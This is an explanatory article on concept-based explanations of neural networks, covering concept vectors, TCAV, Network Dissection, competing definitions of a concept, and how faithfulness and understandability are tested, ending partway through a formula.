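# Finding Human-Understandable Concepts in Neural Networks and Testing Whether They Are Faithful

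## What a concept-based explanation is and what it has to achieve

A concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network does in terms that people already use, such as "striped texture" or "legal language". It is part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning research that tries to make models understandable to the people who build, check or rely on them. It addresses the mismatch between the numbers a network computes with and the words people use to explain things. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of many thousands of pixels, multiplies and adds them using millions of learned numbers, and produces a score for each of its labels. Almost none of the numbers it computes along the way has a name, whereas a person explaining why a photograph shows a zebra would mention its stripes.

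### Activations and directions

An image classifier with "zebra" among its labels can be a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and passes a single number on. The list of numbers that a layer's neurons produce for one photograph is the layer's *activation* for that photograph. If the layer has 2,048 neurons, the activation has 2,048 entries and can be treated as a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

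The information in a layer's activations depends on the layer's depth. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) fitted a simple classifier for each of several concepts at each layer of a network. Colours were easy to pick out at every depth, while objects became easier to pick out in later layers.

To explain a network at a chosen layer, researchers cut it in two there. In the notation of Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the first part, *g*, turns an input *x* into an activation *h*, and the second part, *f*, turns *h* into the output *y*:

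$$h = g(x), \qquad y = f(h) = f(g(x))$$

The cut changes nothing in the computation. It only marks the place where one looks for concepts.

A *direction* is a line through the space of activations, and a single number gives how far an activation lies along it. Suppose the layer had only two neurons and the direction (0.8, 0.6) stood for "striped". A zebra photograph with activation (4, 3) would lie 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 units along it, and a photograph of a brown horse with activation (1, 0) would lie only 0.8 units along it. A direction that stands for a concept is a *concept vector* (many papers write "concept activation vector", or CAV). Kim and colleagues obtained theirs by collecting pictures of striped things and random pictures, and finding the direction that separates the two sets of activations. Separating the two sets does not establish that the direction represents stripes, and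 researchers disagree about what a concept is. The same construction works for language models, where *x* is a passage of text.

### Why heatmaps left people unsatisfied

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the pixels that mattered most for the output. Some methods compute how much the zebra score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others alter parts of the picture and record how the score changes. Sometimes a heatmap is enough. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that identifies horse photographs by a copyright watermark common in that category. A heatmap that highlights the watermark makes the fault obvious.

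The heatmap works in the watermark case because the bright spot contains only one thing. A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but the reader has to guess what the network recognised there. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) points out that a heatmap over a golf ball cannot separate its roundness from its dimples, because both occupy the same pixels. The heatmaps in that comparison also missed the grass around the ball, which was somewhat relevant to the label. Longo and colleagues make a similar point about a face that a model labels "young adult". If the heatmap highlights the teeth, the cue could be their whiteness or the smile.

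People can misjudge what a network relies on when they read a heatmap. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed in it that was sometimes the right label and sometimes a random word. By testing the networks on photographs without captions, they estimated how much each one relied on the picture and how much on the caption. They showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The workers judged correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. They weren't shown concept scores, so the experiment is evidence against heatmaps but doesn't show that people read concept scores any better.

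Results from medicine are also discouraging, but harder to interpret. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares heatmaps with areas that radiologists had outlined on chest X-rays. The hottest point fell inside the outlined area for 57.5% of findings with one model and 38.1% with another, compared with 88.8% for radiologists marking the most representative point. A miss could mean that the heatmap is wrong, or that it is right and the model relies on something outside the diseased area. The heatmap alone is not enough to tell which. Doctors also do not seem to find heatmaps clear. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians and medical students rated how understandable they found several kinds of explanation, from 1 to 5. The heatmap averaged 2.73, below the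 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation.

### What a concept-based explanation contains

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". A heatmap of the picture does not explain the mistake. The paper's own method found two influential concepts, which it interprets as "dirt", common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear while clearing snow from a driveway. If this interpretation is right, the error makes sense: the network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers and treated them as ski pants, the most similar clothing in its training data.

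A concept-based explanation has three parts: a list of concepts, a number for how strongly each is present in the input, and an *importance score* for how much each contributes to the output. In the simplest version, a reader multiplies each concept's presence by its importance and adds up the results. Suppose the zebra photograph has "striped" present at 5 with an importance of 0.2, and "grassland" present at 4 with an importance of 1.5. Stripes then contribute 1 point to the zebra score and grassland 6, for a total of 7. A heatmap can't show that grassland matters far more even though stripes are more strongly present.

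A concept's importance can also apply to a whole category. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues extracted six concepts that they read as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, of which only the first two are parts of a chain saw. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), also includes explanations that tie a concept to a particular neuron and visualisations of what a learned concept looks like in the input. Methods often combine these with explanations that link concepts to categories.

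### Understandable and faithful

Every concept-based explanation should be *understandable*, meaning that its intended readers can recognise, describe and use the concepts in it. It should also be *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) treats these as independent qualities, and the zebra example shows why.

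Suppose the numbers above are true of the model, so that grassland supplies 6 of the 7 points. The explanation "zebra, because of the stripes" is then easy to understand but false of the model, since the same animal would score only 1 in a concrete zoo enclosure with no grassland in view. A printout of every entry of *h* and every weight in *f* would be completely faithful, since anyone could recompute the output from it, but no one would learn anything by reading it.

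The first failure is harder to notice than the second because the reader expected to hear about stripes. Bjøru and colleagues warn that explanations may seem more understandable when they match expectations, so choosing the clearest one can mean choosing the one that confirms a prior belief. *FACE* (2025), which presents a method for extracting concepts, makes a related case for testing explanations on the model's own performance, because human intuition is often a poor guide to what a model does.

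The demands are logically separate, but they conflict in practice. Kumar and Ahuja argue that simplifying an explanation for the reader always discards part of the computation, so some loss of faithfulness is unavoidable. The loss has to be measured for each method, and by their own measure many visually compelling explanations are not faithful.

### Who the readers are

An explanation can meet both demands and still be useless, because what helps depends on the reader. In *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a heatmap that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

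Developers want to find and repair faults. They can work with numbers and odd-looking concepts, and the concept they most need is often one that nobody thought to look for, like the ski pants. Auditors want to know whether a model depends on something it should not. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found the concept "female" highly relevant to the label "apron" in widely used image classifiers. Longo and colleagues note that a bank that rejects a loan application must be able to give the customer a clear reason. For an auditor, an omission is as serious as an error, because a list that leaves out the offending concept makes the model appear not to depend on it.

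Clinicians check an explanation against their own reasoning. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, and 44 said they explain their diagnoses to colleagues by pointing to important signs in the image. Concepts at that level let a specialist disagree with specific parts of a model's reasoning. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found that aneurysms had a relatively high score for the mild grade, although they are typical of a more severe one. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give aneurysms less weight. Clinicians can also be too trusting. Wagner and Schlippe report that half of their participants trusted false AI diagnoses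 across the types of explanation they tested.

Lay users vary most in what they find understandable. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, showed mock-up explanations to 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Most liked the concept-based version because birders teach each other in the same way, by features such as beaks and feathers. Some found its numbers overwhelming ("I sort of tune out with numbers after a while"). Others, with more experience of birds, found concepts in the same explanation, such as "white body", too general and wanted birders' terms like "wingbars" and "rump". The mock-ups did not come from Merlin's actual model, so these interviews are evidence only about understandability.

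### How often researchers define and test what they claim

Research papers give the two demands very uneven attention. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They give the period as 2023–2024, but their results table also has a column for a 2025 conference. Concepts were the most common topic, at 31% of papers. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. Authors claimed to test faithfulness in 56% of the papers and ran user studies in 11%.

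These figures count what papers claim, and the language model did not judge the quality of their faithfulness tests. A hand check of 25 of the model's answers found 88% agreement. The percentages for definitions and testing cover all kinds of explainability papers, so the figures for concept papers alone could differ. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of 2025 papers from one computer vision conference and one language-processing conference, just under 20% included user studies.

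In a wider search, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. They report in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, tested an explanation with people. This is probably an undercount, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed studies mentioned only in the body of a paper. They point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. User studies are rare on either count, though the exact rate depends heavily on which papers are searched and how.

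Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a trained model. Feature attribution, the family that includes heatmaps, was the most common choice at 70.6%, against 29.4% for concept-based explanations (respondents could pick several). Their ways of checking whether an explanation was correct varied:

| How respondents checked correctness | Share of the 34 |
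|---|---|
| Compared it with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Did not check | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |

The most common check is a poor test of faithfulness, because a zoologist would approve an explanation that credits the stripes whether or not the network used them. About three quarters of respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but this is weak evidence that the explanations were accurate, since 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample was also small enough that one person shifts a percentage by about three points, and 70.6% of respondents worked in academia. People who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

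A researcher first decides what will count as a concept, then looks for candidates inside the model, either by testing for concepts chosen in advance or by extracting them without labels. The candidates can be single neurons or learned directions. The researcher then checks that they are stable and that the model learned them, since a method can produce tidy-looking concepts that the model never learned. Next, the researcher names the concepts, scores how well each name fits, tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model, and then tests whether people understand it. Alternatively, the researcher can build the concepts into the network before training it.

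## Deciding what will count as a concept

Researchers have no agreed definition of a concept, and the definition they choose limits what they can find. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that this lack of agreement has led existing methods to obtain concepts in mutually incompatible ways.

It is hard to decide what counts as a concept partly because people use the word for two things. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state that carries information, from its *content*, which is what the information is about. For example, if a direction in activation space represents snow, the direction is the vehicle and snow is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that interpretability researchers often switch between the two. Some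 definitions of "concept" refer to vehicles, some refer to contents, and some require a link between them.

### Six definitions applied to one direction

Suppose photographs of snow or white fur lie far along one direction in an image classifier's activation space, and all other photographs, including those of white walls and white cars, do not. Whether this direction counts as a concept depends on the definition.

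Most researchers who explain image classifiers treat a concept as something people already have words for. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) by default defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Researchers who use this definition need a list of labelled categories and cannot find concepts missing from it. If "snow" and "white fur" are separate entries, the direction matches each poorly, because about half of what it fires on belongs to the other. Some researchers allow combinations. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a method that can label a unit "(water or river) and not blue", and such a method could label the direction "snow or white fur".

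Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a strict definition, close to the classical idea that a concept has conditions which all its members and nothing else meet. A concept pairs a set of descriptions with a set of objects. The objects must be exactly those that satisfy all the descriptions, and the descriptions must be exactly those true of all the objects. If the available descriptions are "snow", "fur" and "white", only "white" is true of every photograph on which the direction fires. But "white" is also true of the walls and cars, on which the direction does not fire, so the two sets do not match and the direction is not a concept. Adding the description "snow or white fur" would make it one without any change to the network.

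Other researchers define their unit by its shape in the space of activations, such as a direction, a flat subspace like a plane, a cluster of points, a cone of neighbouring directions or a curved surface. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take this purely geometric approach in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, and leave experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything. Under such a definition, a direction chosen at random qualifies as readily as the snow direction. The choice of shape also affects the count. If photographs of snow and of white fur form two clusters along the same direction, a researcher would find two concepts by counting clusters but only one by counting directions.

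A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary. People who train one usually treat each entry, or *feature*, as a concept, so what counts as a concept depends on how the SAE was trained. Williams and colleagues describe how experimenters' choices affect how many features an SAE finds and how fine-grained they are, with no principled way to choose between the results. A small dictionary might have one feature for both snow and white fur, while a larger one might split them. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, add that the same SAE can find very different concepts in the same data when only the random starting point changes. According to Joshi and colleagues, a trained SAE shows that one set of directions can rebuild the training activations well, using a few at a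 time, but not that it is the only such set.

Under a more demanding definition, a concept is a hidden cause of the data. Squires and Ravikumar treat concepts as unobserved variables that generate the activations. Researchers in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover such variables, usually assume that the variables generate the photographs or texts themselves. The snow direction is a concept in this sense only if snow and white fur, which it responds to, share a cause. A cold climate might be such a cause, since it produces both. If snow and white fur have separate causes, the direction mixes two concepts.

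This definition assumes that there is a right answer, but the data may not reveal it. In an example adapted from Squires and Ravikumar, suppose the snow direction fires on half of all photographs. One explanation is that half the photographs come from cold places, and the direction fires on all of these and on none from warm places. Another is that three quarters come from cold places, and the direction fires on two thirds of these and on none from warm places. Both explanations fit the observed half, because 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, but they have different implications for a photograph on which the direction does not fire. Under the first, the photograph must come from a warm place. Under the second, there is an even chance that it comes from a cold one.

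One can also define a concept by its effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the activation of a geometric structure both predict a concept and affect the behaviour connected with it. To test the snow direction, one removes it from the activations and looks at the outputs. If the scores for "polar bear" and "ski slope" stay the same, the direction fails, however reliably it activates. Lee, Lanza and Wermter report a case that passes. Removing the units for "tree" from a network that generates pictures produced scenes with fewer trees. Anyone who uses this definition has to specify which outputs matter and on which inputs, because a direction that has no effect on the outputs for one set of photographs could change them for another. The survey by Poeta and colleagues combines this definition with the everyday one by counting as concepts only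 human-interpretable properties of the input that matter to the model's decision.

Barez and colleagues also give the broadest definition. They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across contexts, and it needs no human name. They apply the causal requirement only to the structures that encode concepts. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, also allows for unnamed concepts. It separates textual concepts, such as "effusion" for pneumonia, from visual ones that may have no description in words. The snow direction could qualify if it always responds to the same thing, perhaps a soft, bright, fine-grained surface for which English has no word.

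Such a broad definition risks excluding almost nothing. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and altering it affects the behaviour connected with each. If "snow or white fur" can count as a single concept without a name, a researcher can explain away any polysemantic neuron by declaring that its responses belong together. Anyone using this definition therefore needs independent evidence that the responses belong together, for example that the direction also fires on new materials with the same kind of surface.

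### Whether human vocabulary is enough

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) is a major source of the argument for counting concepts that have no name. It assumes that people and models each have some concepts the other lacks, and that even the concepts they seem to share probably differ when examined closely. One of its examples is a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have reflected a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of.

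If Hewitt and colleagues are right, an ordinary word can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI described a single neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Readers may assume from the name that the neuron responds to whatever they would call sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would use a new word for what the neuron tracks, as a reminder that it only partly overlaps with the human concept. They also argue that words which survive in a language tend to have a useful level of detail. A full record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to be useful, and a remark about a chess program such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to help anyone decide when to trust the program.

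Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They say that models which outperform people are likely to widen the gap, since people do not yet know how to do what those models do. They also accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if one uses enough of them, but say that long descriptions are too cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, nobody could form "houseboat". This concession weakens their title's claim that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary, because if a long description is always available, that vocabulary is only inconvenient.

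Their experiments do not settle the matter either, because they tested length and variety, which are human concepts that already have names. The researchers added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, and trained only the numbers that represent each new word. One word made Gemma much better at keeping to a requested length. Another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model picked 5 and 7 so often that even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen target. The new word raised that chance substantially.

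Only one of the new words was meant to communicate a concept from the model to people. The researchers trained it on pairs of answers, one that Gemma had scored high and one it had scored low, so that the word would capture what Gemma treats as a good answer. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma gave those answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" ones. They then described the results in plain English, as effusive, rich language at one end and a refusal at the other. The new word helped them elicit the concept, but existing words were enough to describe it. Chess provides better evidence that models have concepts people lack, because researchers have extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

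The argument for requiring human concepts is that people need to be able to understand and use an explanation. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues write that people can understand a model only if it uses the same conceptual "alphabet" as they do. For example, a bank customer cannot contest a refusal whose stated reason is a newly coined word. Human concepts also make errors easier to catch, because anyone can check whether a photograph contains snow.

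Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful about what networks learn. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that perform well on new data, and they call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. A network can perform well on new data only by learning regularities in the world, and regularities let a short explanation summarize a lot of data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. This is a reason to hope it is true, but not evidence that it is. The conjecture is also compatible with much of what Hewitt and colleagues believe, since people can come to understand a concept that had no name before.

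There is still disagreement about whether a pattern should count as a concept before anyone understands it. It probably should when a developer is looking for unknown faults, but it should not when a bank is writing a letter to a customer.

### Matching a model's concepts to a person's

Marconato and colleagues make the question more precise by specifying whose concepts an explanation has to match. In their framework, a model and a particular person receive the same photograph. The person describes it with their own concepts, and the model turns it into numbers, some of which the explanation presents as concepts. The person can understand the explanation if they can transfer the names of their own concepts to the model's without changing what the names mean.

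They compare this to a game with knobs. The person has one knob for each of their concepts and a display of the model's variables. Turning the "snow cover" knob makes the scene snowier, and the person watches which variable moves. If they can see which one follows the knob, and how, they can call it "snow cover". In symbols, each of the model's variables *z* has to depend on a single human concept *c*:

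$$z_j = \mu_j\left(c_{\pi(j)},\, n_j\right)$$

The label π(*j*) identifies the human concept matched to variable *j*, *n* is random noise, and μ is the rule that connects concept and variable. Marconato and colleagues call the two vocabularies *aligned* if they meet two conditions. First, while the matching concept stays fixed, the variable must not change when anything else does. Second, as the concept increases, the variable must on average always rise or always fall.

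The snow direction fails the condition about other changes, because the knob for white fur moves it too. A different direction could respond only to snow cover, with a value of 0 for bare ground, 5 for half cover and 0 again for full cover. It would depend on one concept, so it would be *disentangled*, a property that researchers often treat as a sign of interpretability. But a value of 0 could mean either bare ground or full cover, so the person still could not use it. Marconato and colleagues conclude that disentanglement alone does not make a variable understandable.

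Human concepts are rarely fully independent of one another. Heating metal changes its colour, and a person who knows this would not accept the name "temperature" for a variable if changing it had no effect on the model's colour variable. The framework handles these cases by matching groups of related concepts to groups of variables. How complicated the rule within a group can be before people lose track of it is a psychological question that the authors leave to user studies.

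Alignment also affects how much labelled data a researcher needs. Suppose a person has ten independent yes-or-no concepts. If the model's variables mix these concepts together, matching the variables to the concepts can take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labelled examples. If each variable is aligned with one concept, the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, because changing each variable once is enough to find the concept it matches.

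An aligned explanation can still be unfaithful, because alignment does not depend on how the explanation's concepts relate to the model's activations. Alignment also does not guarantee understanding, since a reader may be inattentive or overloaded with information. Alignment need not be perfect, because people communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently. It only has to cover the relevant concepts, so an explanation of why an apple looks ripe must match the reader's idea of red but not of blue.

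In practice, it is hard to find out what the person's concepts are. Marconato and colleagues note that labels from crowd workers, online resources or language models may miss a concept that a particular expert needs, or mix several meanings under one name. They also knew of no alignment measure suited to human concepts that influence one another, as most everyday concepts do.

### Differences between readers and purposes

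A concept that suits one reader can be useless to another. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential to a doctor's explanation but gibberish to the patient. A colour-blind reader may be unable to distinguish wavelengths of light that shaped an image. Concepts also vary by culture. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only through shared experience. Neither has an exact English equivalent, so a list of English labels would leave both out.

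Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular person. Either the model computes an output and one translates it into human terms, or one translates the input into human terms and the person draws the conclusion. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes always give the same answer, and partly interpretable if they agree on only some inputs. Checking every input is impractical, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow only 256 combinations, so a short list of concepts makes the check possible, provided the list keeps everything relevant to the output.

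Even for a single reader, the most useful categories depend on the purpose. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues point out that someone predicting which animals appear near people does better by grouping cats and dogs as pets than by using a zoologist's classification. They also reproduce a hierarchy that other researchers extracted from an image classifier, which seems to group categories by their typical backgrounds. In their view, a concept gets part of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, a head is part of a person, so someone who finds a head should expect a person. A model can therefore identify dogs correctly even if its concept of a dog supports different inferences from a zoologist's.

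Other methods build explanations around examples instead of rules. They store *prototypes*, points in the space of activations that represent typical training examples or parts of them, and compare new inputs with these. Marconato and colleagues report that prototypes are appealing because people often reason from past cases, but that they can match arbitrary mixtures of foreground and background. A method that resembles human reasoning can therefore still produce prototypes that people would not recognise.

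Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without treating any one level as the real one, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether the aim is to predict it, control it or detect deception. This view conflicts with the hope of recovering the hidden causes of the data, which assumes that one division is correct. Some divisions can still be better than others for a given task. A dictionary that separates wet snow from powder might help someone forecast avalanches but clutter an explanation of an animal classifier, and evidence about each task could show this difference.

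### What to write down before starting

The definition, the reader and the purpose together determine what evidence would be relevant, so a researcher should record them before looking for concepts. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly what quantity a study is meant to estimate, which alterations to the model would test it, and which rival explanations the evidence could not rule out. They illustrate the danger of overclaiming with language models that refuse harmful requests:

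| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusals | One can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes at this layer affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new attacks |
| For one prompt, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work for other prompts |

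For the snow direction, the definition might read: "A direction counts as 'snow' if it fires on snow and nothing else, and if removing it lowers the 'ski slope' score." The note should also specify the layer and the test photographs. If the intended readers are wildlife biologists, the note should record whether they need "snow" or something finer, such as "fresh snow". Ideally, some of them should label the test photographs.

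The researcher should then write in the note what would count as failure, choosing the thresholds before anyone sees the results. For example, they might reject the name "snow" if more than one in ten of the photographs on which the direction fires most strongly contain no snow, or if removing the direction lowers the "ski slope" score no more than removing a random one. A direction that fires equally on snow and white fur would fail the first test. Without the note, the researcher could look at the same photographs, rename the direction "winter" and report a success.

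## Testing for concepts chosen in advance

After defining a concept such as "snow", a researcher can look for it in a trained network in two established ways. They can check whether an existing neuron responds to the parts of pictures that people have labelled as snow, or they can collect pictures of snow and use them to learn a new direction in the network's activations. Both methods require someone to choose the concepts and supply the examples, and many of the known faults come from those choices and examples.

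### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched neurons to concepts using Broden, a collection of images labelled with about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The labels for objects and their parts mark individual pixels. A collection used to look for concepts, such as Broden, is called a *probe dataset*, and it often differs from the model's training data.

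The method works on convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same weights at many positions across a picture. The neuron therefore produces a grid of numbers, its *activation map*, with high values where it responds strongly. The procedure for one neuron is:

1. Run every picture in the probe dataset through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
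3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is marked, labelled or both.

This ratio is the *intersection over union* (IoU). If *M* is the marked area and *L* the labelled area,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

Suppose the neuron marks 400 pixels of a photograph, the label "snow" covers 500, and 200 are in both. The union counts the shared pixels once, so it has 400 + 500 − 200 = 700 pixels, and the score is 200/700, or about 0.29. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04, so 0.29 would pass easily.

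One good photograph does not guarantee a pass, because the sums run over the whole dataset. If the only other picture has 6,300 pixels of snow and the neuron marks nothing in it, the score falls to 200/7,000, or about 0.03, and the neuron fails. The cut-off is also stricter than it looks. If a neuron marks 0.5% of all pixels and they all fall inside a concept that covers 5%, it scores only 0.1.

If a neuron meets the threshold for several concepts, the method reports the one with the highest score. A neuron labelled "snow" might therefore score almost as well for "white fur". To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online workers the image patches that activated each neuron most and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they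 accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. These figures cover only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description, so they are probably higher than they would be for all neurons.

A neuron that consistently responds to something missing from the probe dataset will still score badly, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of dataset can also change the label of a neuron that scores well. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using a different part of Broden each time, and 60 of them received very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" the first time and "horse" the second. Polysemanticity does not seem to be the main explanation, because a neuron's score for the other dataset's label was usually below 0.04.

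### Learning a concept vector from examples

Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the best-known way to test for a concept that may be spread over many neurons. TCAV first fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of concept examples, sometimes only a few dozen, from those of random counter-examples. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the concept vector *v* is its *normal*, the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the concept examples.

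The next step is to measure whether moving along this direction raises the score for a label such as "zebra". If *h* is a photograph's activation and *f<sub>k</sub>* turns activations into the score for label *k*, the photograph's *sensitivity* to the concept is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{f_k(h + \varepsilon v) - f_k(h)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla f_k(h) \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇*f<sub>k</sub>*(*h*) lists how fast the score rises as each neuron's activation rises. The TCAV score is the share of the label's photographs for which the sensitivity is positive:

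$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of photographs of class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of photographs of class } k}$$

With the earlier two-neuron vector for "striped", (0.8, 0.6), the calculation for four zebra photographs might go as follows:

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | Yes |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | Yes |
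| C | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.04 | Yes |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 | No |

Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. This means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for three quarters of the photographs. The 0.75 counts any increase, however small, so it doesn't mean that stripes supply 75% of the zebra score.

A classifier will find some boundary even between two random sets of pictures, so a score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random counter-examples, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The test removed a result in which "dotted" had scored highly for zebras at one layer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random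 pictures in place of concept examples. If the "striped" vectors average 0.75 and the random ones 0.52, the researcher tests whether that gap is larger than the variation between runs would explain. A pass shows that the concept examples have something in common that affects the label, though it may be something other than stripes.

The best early evidence for TCAV comes from networks that Kim and colleagues trained on captioned photographs, because they had an independent estimate of how much each network relied on the picture. The networks relied on the picture to identify cabs regardless of how reliable the captions were, and the picture's TCAV score was always high. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and its TCAV score increased as the captions became less reliable. However, a caption and a photograph are much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts.

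### Making the score more stable

A TCAV score can change from one run to the next. With slightly different counter-examples, the sensitivity of photograph C could be −0.04 instead of 0.04, and the score would drop from 0.75 to 0.50. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a concept vector shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random counter-examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models were consistent with this result. But in most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as *N* grew. They attribute this largely to borderline inputs such as photograph C, whose sensitivity can change sign no matter how precise the vector is. They advise dividing the counter-examples among several modest runs and averaging the scores.

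Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend the opposite, which is to use all the examples to train a single vector. They can do this because they replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

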